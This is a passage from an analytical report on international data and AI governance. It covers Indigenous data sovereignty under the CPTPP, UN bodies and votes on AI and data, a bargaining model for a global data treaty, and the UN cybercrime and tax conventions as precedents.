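Mitchell and Samlidis think the Tribunal got the trade law wrong, or at least gave too much weight to things other than the law. They argue that the CPTPP and similar agreements leave governments ample room to protect Indigenous data. The article discloses that the ministry had engaged Mitchell as an expert witness in the inquiry.

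Much of the argument concerns how little the data clauses cover. The electronic commerce chapter does not apply to information that a government, or someone acting on its behalf, holds or processes. If New Zealand set up a cloud service for Māori health data with a private company and Māori partners, the localisation ban would probably not apply. The exemption for government purchasing covers the buying process, but perhaps not a storage rule that continues afterwards. Several members also have reservations for measures that favour Indigenous people.

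New Zealand has a stronger provision. Under article 29.6, nothing in the CPTPP prevents it from adopting "measures it deems necessary to accord more favourable treatment to Māori". New Zealand judges the necessity for itself, and a trade panel may not interpret the Treaty of Waitangi. The measure still must not be used to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably against people from other member countries, or as a disguised restriction on trade. In an earlier report the Tribunal had accepted that the clause would probably work substantially as intended, but it objected that the Treaty requires more than favourable treatment. For instance, a law giving Māori authority over certain databases might be better described as a division of power than as a preference.

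They add that regulatory chill is very hard to prove, because it consists of laws that nobody passed. If the possibility of a challenge is enough for a breach, then almost any new treaty clause that could affect Māori would fail until a panel had interpreted it, and New Zealand could hardly sign a modern trade agreement. They also complain that the Tribunal never said how much flexibility would have been enough. They see the clearer wording in later agreements as ordinary improvement in drafting, whereas the Tribunal took it as evidence that the CPTPP was uncertain.

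Mitchell and Samlidis seem to be right on the narrow question of whether New Zealand would lose a case. A complaining government would have to overcome the limits on the chapter's scope, the public policy exception and article 29.6, and it would have to be willing to spend time challenging a protection for Māori. The conclusion is weaker for countries without a clause like New Zealand's, and weaker still for localisation rules under the USMCA.

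The Tribunal, however, applied a different standard by asking whether the Crown had actively protected Māori interests. A government can keep the power to protect something for decades without using it. Mitchell and Samlidis partly concede this in their conclusion, where they accept that merely preserving policy space might count as a minimum or passive standard and suggest that future agreements could contain positive duties on Indigenous data. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga's *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade* overstates the ruling when it says the Tribunal found that the rules caused prejudice by restricting future Māori systems of governance. The Tribunal did find prejudice, but it based this on risk, and according to MFAT it admitted that it was hard to tell whether the risks would turn into actual harm.

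Mitchell and Samlidis also distinguish between two kinds of Indigenous data sovereignty, which helps explain why the two sides argue about different things. "External" sovereignty is a government's ability to keep data out of foreign hands on a people's behalf, while "internal" sovereignty is the people's own control over their data, including against that government. Nearly all the policy space they find in trade agreements is for the external kind. Even if New Zealand used every exception to keep Māori data in the country, the data might be held in a ministry's database in Wellington with no Māori body in charge of it. A localisation rule would also have done little about the te reo Māori audio that OpenAI used to train Whisper, because it was already on the open web.

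## What have states agreed about AI and data at the United Nations?

At the United Nations, all 193 member states can address data and AI as subjects in their own right, whereas a trade agreement covers data as part of a wider deal and applies only to the countries that sign it. Since 2024, UN member states have adopted a compact on digital policy, asked a working group for advice on data governance, and created a panel of scientists and a yearly conference on AI. None of these decisions requires a state to change its laws, and in 2026 governments began to disagree openly about how much the UN should do.

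### Which UN decisions bind states

Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own budget, organs and appointments, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations. It can therefore create a panel by resolution, but a paragraph in the same resolution urging governments to protect privacy is soft law, which is not legally binding.

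States take on legal duties at the UN by ratifying treaties, two of which matter for data. One is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. In 1988 the committee of experts that monitors the covenant interpreted this to mean that national law must regulate how governments and private bodies hold personal information on computers. China has signed the covenant but has never ratified it.

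The other treaty is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. Parties must give their investigators powers to preserve and seize electronic data, and help one another obtain electronic evidence of serious crimes. The convention enters into force after 40 states have ratified it. It is probably the closest the UN has come to a binding agreement on moving data across borders, but it covers data police seek and has little to do with data companies collect for profit.

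| Decision | Date | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | No vote | Recommendations |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | No vote | Political commitments and a request for a working group |
| Convention against Cybercrime | December 2024 | No vote | Binding on states that ratify it, once 40 have |
| Mandates of the AI Panel and Dialogue | August 2025 | No vote | Two new UN bodies, no new duties for states |
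| Appointment of the AI Panel | February 2026 | 117–2–2 | 40 members in office until February 2029 |
| Russian draft on AI governance | November 2026 | 79–57–47, in committee | Recommendations, if the full Assembly adopts it |

### The Global Digital Compact

The Assembly's first general resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, began as an American draft. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador, introduced it and said that it should complement the coming negotiations on a digital compact, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). World leaders adopted that compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a longer declaration. The Assembly had first voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider a late Russian amendment about keeping the UN out of states'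 domestic affairs. Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua sided with Russia, as they did again two years later.

The Global Digital Compact has five objectives, and most of its commitments have a deadline of 2030. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* divides the fourth objective, on data, into privacy and security, standards for exchanging data, data for development, cross-border flows, and interoperability. On cross-border flows, the most contested area, governments promised only to keep consulting about how data could move "with trust". They did not settle the disagreement between countries that want a ban on data localisation, like the one in the CPTPP, and countries that want to keep the option of storing data at home.

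Interoperability means that different countries' rules can work together without being identical, as when one regulator accepts a certificate issued under another country's law. In paragraph 48, states promise to promote it and ask the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". They encourage the group to report to the General Assembly by its 81st session, which began in September 2026. Its recommendations "may include" fundamental principles, proposals for interoperability, ideas on sharing the benefits of data, and options for safe data flows. In paragraph 49, states promise to continue the discussion and pursue "common understandings". ITU's *Interoperable data governance* sets out this wording.

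This language is cautious even for soft law. Neither paragraph mentions a treaty, and the working group could fulfil its mandate under paragraph 48 without recommending any principles. But the compact put data governance on the Assembly's agenda and set a deadline. Before that, a government that wanted to discuss data as a general question had to choose among a trade body, a privacy convention with 55 parties and a group of rich countries. Paragraph 48 lists the sharing of benefits alongside data flows, which few trade agreements do, but it does not mention Indigenous Peoples.

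### A working group of governments, companies and academics

In March 2025 the commission's bureau settled on 27 governments and 27 members from outside government. Seven of the governments are African, six Asian, five Latin American or Caribbean, three eastern European, and six from the group the UN calls Western European and Other States. Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States have seats, while Mexico, New Zealand and Russia do not. The members from outside government are eight from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four from the technical community (the people who run and engineer the internet). An Indigenous people's own government does not fit well into any of these categories. Other states and organisations can attend as observers and contribute to the discussion.

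The group spent its first two meetings, in May and July 2025, arguing about its terms of reference. It started from scratch instead of accepting the bureau's draft, which appears to be ICC Sweden's *Suggested Terms of Reference for the UN CSTD Multi-Stakeholder Working Group*. That document would have had the group examine how to share the benefits of data fairly, "particularly for developing countries and marginalized communities", and its guiding principles included giving priority to the views of marginalised groups.

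The United States objected to references to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 in areas including poverty, health and education. Austria, Brazil, Canada, Ecuador, Indonesia and Switzerland wanted to keep the compact's language on the goals and on equity. The American delegation also argued that each sovereign state should decide how to govern data, so the group should exchange information and help countries build expertise but not draft universal principles. The Gambia and members from civil society wanted the text to mention power imbalances and remedies for them.

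The compromise was to describe the mandate only as "articulated in Paragraph 48". This avoided a dispute over which of the compact's phrases to repeat, and nobody had to give up a position. It also left marginalised communities out of the statement of the mandate, because paragraph 48 does not mention them.

Members disagreed almost as strongly about how to record disagreement. Many wanted the report to set out differing views where members could not agree. The United States wanted every published document, including any summary of dissent, to have everyone's approval, which would have let one delegation block publication of a view it opposed. According to Digital Watch, the group decided to work by consensus and try to agree on a description of its differences. If members cannot agree on a description for a particular issue, the chair writes a note. The note must be balanced and may not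 present either side as the majority or the minority, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an objection came from one government or twenty.

### Principles, interoperability, benefits and flows

The group divided its work into the four subjects listed in paragraph 48, each with one facilitator from a government and one from outside government. Tanzania and Alejandro Saucedo of Zalando, a German online retailer, led on principles. Indonesia and Renata Ávila of the Open Knowledge Foundation led on interoperability, Brazil and Nick Ashton-Hart of the consultancy APCO on benefit-sharing, and Ecuador and the computer scientist Wendy Hall on data flows. All four governments are from the Global South, although facilitating a survey and a synthesis report gives them less power than facilitating a draft treaty would.

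The facilitators sent questions in August 2025 and received between 23 and 31 contributions on each subject. The commission's secretariat summarised them for the third meeting that September. On principles, it compared existing texts, including European, Chinese and OECD ones, and proposed a baseline centred on people and their rights. It also identified conflicts that a list of principles would not settle, such as those between openness and privacy, and between national sovereignty and the free movement of data. On interoperability, contributors described ways for countries to cooperate without full harmonisation, but some warned that linking systems could lower data protection standards and strengthen dominant companies. The summary on data flows covered European transfer rules and trade agreements that limit data localisation, and noted the concern that unequal power can make flows extractive.

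The contributors on benefit-sharing wanted "benefits" to include social, cultural and environmental gains as well as money. It is harder to work out what anyone owes. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, or ODET (2026), explained in a submission for a November 2026 meeting of the commission that much of the value of data comes from combining and reusing it. After a company has merged thousands of datasets to train a model, it is difficult to say how much each one contributed. In the example of the Zapotec elder, nobody could easily show what share of the speech recognition model's accuracy, or of the company's revenue, came from one recording.

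ODET described a way around this that people had discussed at a consultation in Pretoria. A South African speech dataset is free for African researchers, and other users pay a fee that funds the creation of local data. The holder collects the money when it grants access, so nobody has to trace the data through the finished product. This seems practical for an archive that can still refuse a download. It would not help with recordings already on the open web, such as those OpenAI used for Whisper.

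At the same consultation, participants called for communal consent to sharing knowledge that African communities hold in common. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus later made a similar call about AI. ODET recommended that international discussions recognise such consent, but its recommendation is advisory and no government has to respond to it.

ODET had also held a workshop in February 2026 at the request of member states, who wanted to hear from people running shared data projects. One speaker's project had spent years reconciling incompatible records on deforestation, land use and rivers in the Amazon. Another, in Malawi, had started from almost nothing and collected thousands of voice recordings so that people could report emergencies from a basic mobile phone. ODET took the states' request as a sign that the debate on principles had advanced further than the practical evidence.

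### The report to the General Assembly

The group's original work plan scheduled its last meeting for April 2026. In 2025 its chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died, and the bureau nominated Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, as interim chair. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body that serves as the commission's secretariat, then called a sixth meeting for 18 and 19 June 2026. The agenda was to discuss the zero draft, a first version for members to negotiate (UNCTAD, *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, 2026). Members were still preparing the report at their seventh meeting, on 8 and 9 September, according to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026).

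The compact's deadline leaves some room because a session of the Assembly lasts a year. In 2025, members asked whether they could report later in the 81st session, which might let the commission review the draft at its 2027 meeting. Through the autumn of 2025, the group agreed only on procedure: its mandate, its timetable, its four subjects and its method of recording dissent. The progress report is the first document in which governments could agree on principles for data. Even if they do, the next step under paragraph 49 is more discussion at the UN.

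### The AI Panel and the Global Dialogue

The compact also provided for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Their mandates cover only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its main task is to write an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, so the Panel might conclude that speech recognition works badly in most African languages, but it would not tell governments which law to pass. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, showed "considerable flexibility"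 in the negotiations. The bloc's main demands were that developing countries take a full part in shaping AI governance and get help building expertise. The EU put more weight on the Panel's scientific independence.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Secretary-General put forward 40 names for the Panel and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

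Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained. The United Kingdom had a more general concern about trust, and asked the Panel's members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

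The Panel first met in March 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres told the experts that they had a huge responsibility to help shape how people use AI, according to UN News' *The world is looking to you for clarity* (2026). The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Ressa called the Panel the world's "first standing independent scientific body on AI" during the co-chairs' briefing to member states, according to a United Nations transcript. The Panel has since issued a preliminary report, which ODET used in its submission on data governance.

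The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* describes it as a space for governments and others to deliberate on pressing problems with AI, and dates its formal launch to 25 September 2025. The August resolution allows subjects including safety, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, the gap in capacity between rich and poor countries, and the compatibility of national rules. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

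Roberto Viola of the European Commission delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), at the Geneva meeting. The statement called the meeting the first dedicated to AI governance for all UN members, and also supported Indigenous participation. But delegates had no mandate to adopt rules there. The August resolution provides for the two co-chairs to summarise the discussion, and their summary does not commit anyone else to its contents.

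For the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs may hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact planned for the Assembly's next session. They would not be binding, but delegations have a reason to fight over them now, because wording agreed in one UN negotiation tends to reappear in the next.

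### The vote on Russia's AI resolution

In November 2026 Russia put a draft resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes all 193 member states. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which took the figures from a UN press release. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, but 47 is more likely because it brings the total to 183 rather than 178, and the committee recorded totals of 183 and 184 on two other texts covered in the same release.

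The vote took place no later than 24 November, New York time. EconoTimes gives 25 November, which is the date of the press release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, published the result shortly after noon on the 25th in Beijing, when it was still about 11 p.m. on the 24th in New York.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. Under it, the Assembly would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development and address support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Sputnik's account of the text, *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), emphasised that AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies, and that developing countries should have more access to it.

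Little of this was new. As Kommersant quotes it, the draft's clause on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems closely follows a sentence in the 2024 American resolution, which every state had let pass without a vote. So the 57 governments that voted against the Russian text were not rejecting that principle.

Their stated objections were mostly about process. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive discussions had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus. These complaints are reasonable if one thinks the compromise of August 2025 is fragile, since any resolution that restates the purposes of the Panel and the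 Dialogue could change them. Russia replied that its text created no duplicate processes. Some governments may also have been reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine, though they did not give that as a reason.

The United States made a more substantive complaint, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This fits the position it had taken on the Panel in February and in the data working group the year before. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against.

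Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating, using and setting rules for AI. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. But states could share that aim without approving of how Russia pursued it. Mexico voted in favour but called for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue, which was close to what the opponents asked for.

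Zambia abstained for a different reason, saying that nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Of all the reported statements, Zambia's bears most directly on who writes the rules. All member states have the right to attend, but a small ministry may be unable to spare an official for a week in New York, let alone one who has spent months following the drafts.

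A year earlier, another Second Committee text, on information technology for development, met much less resistance. Only Argentina and the United States voted against it, and only Israel abstained (United Nations, 2025). The two texts differed in subject and sponsor, so the comparison does not prove that support for UN work on technology has collapsed.

Russia is selective about what it wants the UN to discuss. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on military AI in another Assembly committee that November. One of these, which provided for informal exchanges in Geneva, later passed the full Assembly by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. North Korea also voted against it, and Belarus and Nicaragua abstained.

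Russia's own draft was due before the full Assembly in December 2026. The same states vote there as in the committee, and an ordinary resolution needs only more votes for than against, so it will probably pass unless many governments change their votes. The 79 votes in favour came from about two-fifths of the UN's members, which is enough for a recommendation but limited support for a treaty, especially with the United States and the EU opposed.

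## Could international bargaining produce a global data law?

A majority of UN members can adopt a treaty over the objections of a powerful state, but they cannot make that state ratify it. A global data law would therefore have to be acceptable to both the governments whose companies hold most of the world's data and the governments whose people supply much of it. In 2025 and 2026 the two groups wanted quite different things.

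### What the main powers want

On 18 February 2026 Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, signed a cable ordering American diplomats to lobby against foreign laws that restrict how American technology companies handle data. The State Department argued that such laws disrupt data flows, limit AI and cloud services, and make censorship easier, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24, *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). It cited the GDPR as an example of an unnecessary burden. It also gave diplomats talking points promoting the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico and others set up in 2022. Companies can obtain certificates under the forum's rules to show that they protect personal data.

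The United States also wants to limit some data flows, though. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts transfers of bulk sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia and several other countries.

The EU wants its protections to follow data abroad. In *The Future of Data Governance for Development*, a student research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute, Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe the European approach as based on rights, the American one on markets and the Chinese one on the state. These labels are rough, since European officials also worry about depending on American cloud companies, and the Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR to help AI developers.

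China treats data as a matter of national security and economic planning. Maciel notes that it has formally made data a "factor of production", alongside land and labour. Its rules on sending data abroad are among the strictest in the world, yet it presents itself to other countries as a supporter of sharing. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Chinese document of October 2026, the "Xiong'an Vision", called for AI rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

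India's privacy law gives the government wide discretion, and India is building public digital systems, such as an open network for online shopping, that reduce the need for foreign platforms. It also has a large industry that processes data for foreign clients and would suffer if other countries stopped sending data to India. In September 2025 India chaired a meeting of foreign ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that the ministers wanted AI governance under the UN, with regard for national sovereignty and data protection.

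The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for about two-thirds of the world's states, puts development first. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation asked the Geneva dialogue on AI for money, training, technology transfer and "fair access to data". It also wanted governments to remain free to choose their own rules. On data for development, the group saw merit only in "further exploring" the idea. It did not ask companies to pay for data or propose that its members restrict data exports. The South Centre (2025), a think tank run by developing countries, had gone further at a G20 meeting in Cape Town, where it defended national rules that reflect "fair remuneration for data contributions".

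If a Kenyan hospital wanted to send a million chest scans to an American company building a diagnostic model, the American government would want no barrier to the transfer. A European regulator would ask whether patients could still enforce their rights afterwards, and a Chinese regulator would want to examine the export beforehand. A G77 negotiator might ask for computers and training for Kenyan radiologists, and the Kenyan treasury might prefer a fee.

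Most of these demands are compatible. The hospital could remove the patients' names, obtain a permit, collect a fee and send the scans. The demands conflict when a government wants to refuse the transfer, or wants its own security services to read the data, because no payment can reconcile a refusal with the free flow of data.

Even governments that use the same words may want different laws. Maciel points out that "data sovereignty" can refer to information security, personal privacy, communities' economic rights or national development, and that the slogan often hides which one a government means. IT for Change's *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* reports an analysis of the submissions to the UN working group on data governance. One recurring tension was between freer data flows and countries' unequal ability to make money from them.

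### Bargaining power and outside options

A party's outside option is what it would have if the talks failed. A party with a good outside option loses less by leaving, so the other side has to offer it more. In the simplest model, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, each of two parties receives the value of its outside option plus half of the extra value the agreement creates. If the treaty is worth V in total and the outside options are worth a and b, the first party gets a + (V − a − b)/2.

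The figures in this illustration are invented. A data treaty is worth 10 in total. Without it, the bloc that hosts the large technology firms would get 7, because its firms can already collect most of the data they need, and the states supplying data would get 1. The treaty therefore adds 2, and splitting that equally gives the host bloc 8 and the suppliers 2.

If the suppliers jointly restrict access to their data and this cuts the host bloc's outside option to 4, the treaty adds 5 instead of 2. The host bloc then gets 6.5 and the suppliers get 3.5. The suppliers have gained 1.5 without making the treaty any more valuable. They gain half a point for every point they take off the host bloc's outside option.

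| Situation (invented figures) | Host's outside option | Suppliers' outside option | Value the treaty adds | Host gets | Suppliers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Joint restriction | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Joint restriction that also costs the suppliers 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| No restriction, and the host has signed separate deals with some suppliers | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

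Restricting data would probably hurt the suppliers too, for example if their own exporters lost business. In the table, they still get 3 instead of 2 if the talks succeed, but they get 0 instead of 1 if the talks fail.

Each separate deal, however, makes a general treaty less necessary for the United States. In its 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia, the United States secured data transfers by offering terms on tariffs. In the numerical example, once the host's outside option reaches 9, the host gains nothing by signing the treaty.

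A joint restriction is also hard to maintain. Say seven supplier countries would divide their 3.5 equally, getting 0.5 each. The host could offer one of them 1 to leave the group. If that country's data could replace everyone else's, the host would be back in its old position, with 8 minus the 1 it paid. The host and that country would gain, and the other six would lose.

How easily one country's data can replace another's depends on the kind of data. Photographs of traffic are available almost anywhere, but good recordings of Wolof are not. Maciel notes that using data does not use it up, so a restriction cannot take back what companies have already copied. Maciel also notes that combining datasets yields insights that none of them would give alone, so many countries acting together could withhold much more value than they could separately.

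The sum leaves out how gains and losses are divided within each state. Of the suppliers' 3.5, a treasury might take 3 in licence fees and local technology firms might gain 1, while an Indigenous people whose recordings the government had licensed lost 0.5. The total would still be 3.5, and the negotiators could report a success. A people without a seat in the negotiations affects the result only to the extent that its government chooses to count its losses. The model also assumes that everything has a price. If the Zapotec community in the earlier example does not want outsiders to use its story, a larger share of the licence fees does not give it what it wants.

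Equal division is an assumption too. A government that needs a loan by Friday will accept less than half.

### Ways to reach an agreement

A full treaty would cover privacy, data transfers, government access and payment in one text. Negotiators could then trade one subject for another, for example by guaranteeing data flows in return for money for computing centres in Africa. But a dispute over any subject can hold up the whole treaty. Surveillance alone might cause such a delay, since European courts have twice struck down data arrangements with the United States, a close ally, over that issue.

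In a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and a permanent conference of members, then add detailed protocols later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mainly required research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later. A data framework could start with a duty to maintain an independent regulator, and later protocols could cover cross-border investigations or payment for AI training data. The order would matter, because if a protocol guaranteeing data flows came first, the countries supplying the data would have given up their main leverage before anyone discussed benefits.

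A club of willing states avoids the problem of the least willing government by leaving that government out. Examples include the privacy forum that Rubio's diplomats promote, the CPTPP, and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. Clubs can add members, but those who join later accept rules that others wrote. According to Mills, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 UN member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

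Common principles are easier to adopt because they are not binding, although the United States has resisted even these in the UN working group. Harmonised contracts may be more useful. Maciel reports that the UN Commission on International Trade Law is developing shared rules for contracts that provide data across borders. A Ghanaian archive and a German company could use such rules even if their governments had not agreed on privacy or surveillance.

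Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own laws and accept each other's as good enough, as the EU and Japan did in 2019. This would be hard to extend to all 193 UN members, because they form 18,528 pairs (193 × 192 ÷ 2) and the countries in each pair would have to assess each other. Regional blocs would reduce the number, but countries with weak regulators would still fail most of the assessments, and their people often have the least protection now.

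A framework seems the most promising of these designs for an agreement open to all states, because governments that disagree about payment or surveillance can still join the general part. But it could remain a set of general promises for decades.

### The cybercrime convention

Two recent UN negotiations, one on cybercrime and one on tax, went ahead because majorities outvoted powerful states.

The cybercrime convention began as a Russian project. Russia had helped prepare the Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention of 2001, but never signed it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* traces the Russian alternative to a 2016 forum for security services in St Petersburg. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a global treaty. The United States and the EU voted against.

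They then took part in the drafting and made a considerable difference. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024), a policy brief funded by the British government, describes Western and many Latin American states pushing for a shorter list of crimes and for human rights safeguards. The Council of Europe supported the process from 2022 to keep the new text consistent with its own treaty (Council of Europe, *United Nations treaty on cybercrime agreed by the Ad Hoc Committee*). The final list of crimes was much narrower than Russia had wanted, but Canada and New Zealand failed to limit police cooperation to those crimes, so investigators can ask for electronic evidence of any offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

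At the final session in August 2024, Iran called for a series of votes to remove safeguards, including a clause that forbids reading the convention as permission to suppress human rights. Delegates kept that clause by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty*. India and Russia were among the states that wanted to delete it. The talks had begun after a vote that their opponents lost, but this vote kept wording those opponents wanted. The committee then adopted the whole text by consensus.

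*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries have signed the convention, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States has not. Only three countries had ratified it by early December 2026, and it needs 40. Even Russia, which proposed the convention, intends to ratify it with reservations, which are formal exceptions to parts of a treaty. By comparison, the Budapest Convention, which started as a regional agreement, has 82 parties.

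Some governments already want to add a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences involving personal data and "historical content", and has a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. The EU wants evidence of a gap in the law before any new crimes are created, and Britain, New Zealand and Norway have asked for similar restraint. Governments were due to discuss the protocol at the UN in January 2027.

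One risk of a framework convention on data is that the protocols that let states leave hard subjects for later also give governments that lost the first negotiation another chance.

### The tax convention

The tax negotiations began because many developing countries thought the OECD, where rich countries had led the work on international tax rules, neglected their interests. In December 2022 the General Assembly adopted a resolution from Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, to open talks at the UN. The talks are meant to produce a framework convention with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The services protocol includes digital services (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*), so it covers some of the income that companies earn from data in countries where they have no office.

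The American delegate walked out on the first day of the organisational session in February 2025. He said that the treaty's goals conflicted with American priorities and that his government intended to oppose the outcome. Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2025) reports that he urged others to follow him and that none did.

Delegates spent most of the rest of that session debating voting rules. European governments wanted every decision to require consensus, while most African governments wanted a simple majority. Singapore, though a developing country in UN terms and a member of the G77, warned that few states would adopt tax rules imposed by a simple majority. Norway and Mexico suggested a two-thirds majority where consensus failed. France, with Britain, Czechia, Italy and Malta, then proposed an amendment requiring consensus. Delegates rejected it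 by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025).

Accounts differ on what they adopted instead. According to the bulletin's introduction, all matters of substance need a two-thirds majority. Damiani, in *United Nations makes progress on development of universal cooperation convention*, quotes Tove Maria Ryding of Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, who attended the session and said that protocols need a two-thirds majority but the convention itself needs only a simple majority. Ryding is probably right, since the bulletin also records Canada complaining afterwards about a simple majority.

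European governments stayed in the UN tax convention negotiations after losing the vote. By July 2026 there were drafts of all three agreements. Campaigners welcomed the progress but found important parts missing or vague. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) lists the article on dividing taxing rights fairly between countries among those that still had no practical effect.

Negotiators of the UN tax convention met again in Nairobi from 30 November 2026. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, keeps a running record of the talks, *UN tax convention* (2025). It describes how Zambia, speaking for the African Group, tried to change a promise to "explore" measures against harmful tax practices into a promise to "adopt" them. Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Spain and Switzerland opposed the change. Ireland, on behalf of all 27 EU members, wanted protocols to be optional and existing agreements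 to continue. Kenya argued that existing standards should adapt to the new convention. The committee is due to deliver its texts to the General Assembly in September 2027, so no country can join yet.

A voting rule can stop a few rich countries from blocking a draft, but European governments still have influence because they can decline to ratify it. The cybercrime convention suggests that opponents will sign a text they helped change, at least when it also offers them a benefit. That convention offered evidence for their police. A data treaty would need to offer the United States a similar benefit, and guaranteed data flows are the obvious candidate. As long as the United States can get those guarantees from one country at a time, it has little reason to make concessions for them at the UN.

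States could still write a treaty without the United States, forming a supplier coalition with a secretariat. Its members could use common terms for data exports, help each other investigate companies, and refuse to undercut one another. They could not make an American court enforce their rules, but American companies would have to comply to operate in their markets.

### Bargaining together

Mejias's Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, a proposed alliance of communities and civil society groups, takes its name from the Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from 1961, during the era of decolonisation, and has 120 member countries. In *Decolonisation, Global Data Law, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Roberts and Montoya note that the original movement has not taken up data colonialism. They think Mejias's version is more viable because communities would drive it.

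Under such an arrangement an Indigenous people could join in its own name, which it cannot do in the G77. Communities can also withhold data, as Te Hiku Media did with its archive, and several archives could agree on a common licence and refuse to undercut each other. But a community group cannot tax a company, require an export permit or block an app. In the numerical example, its members could lower the host's outside option only for data they still hold.

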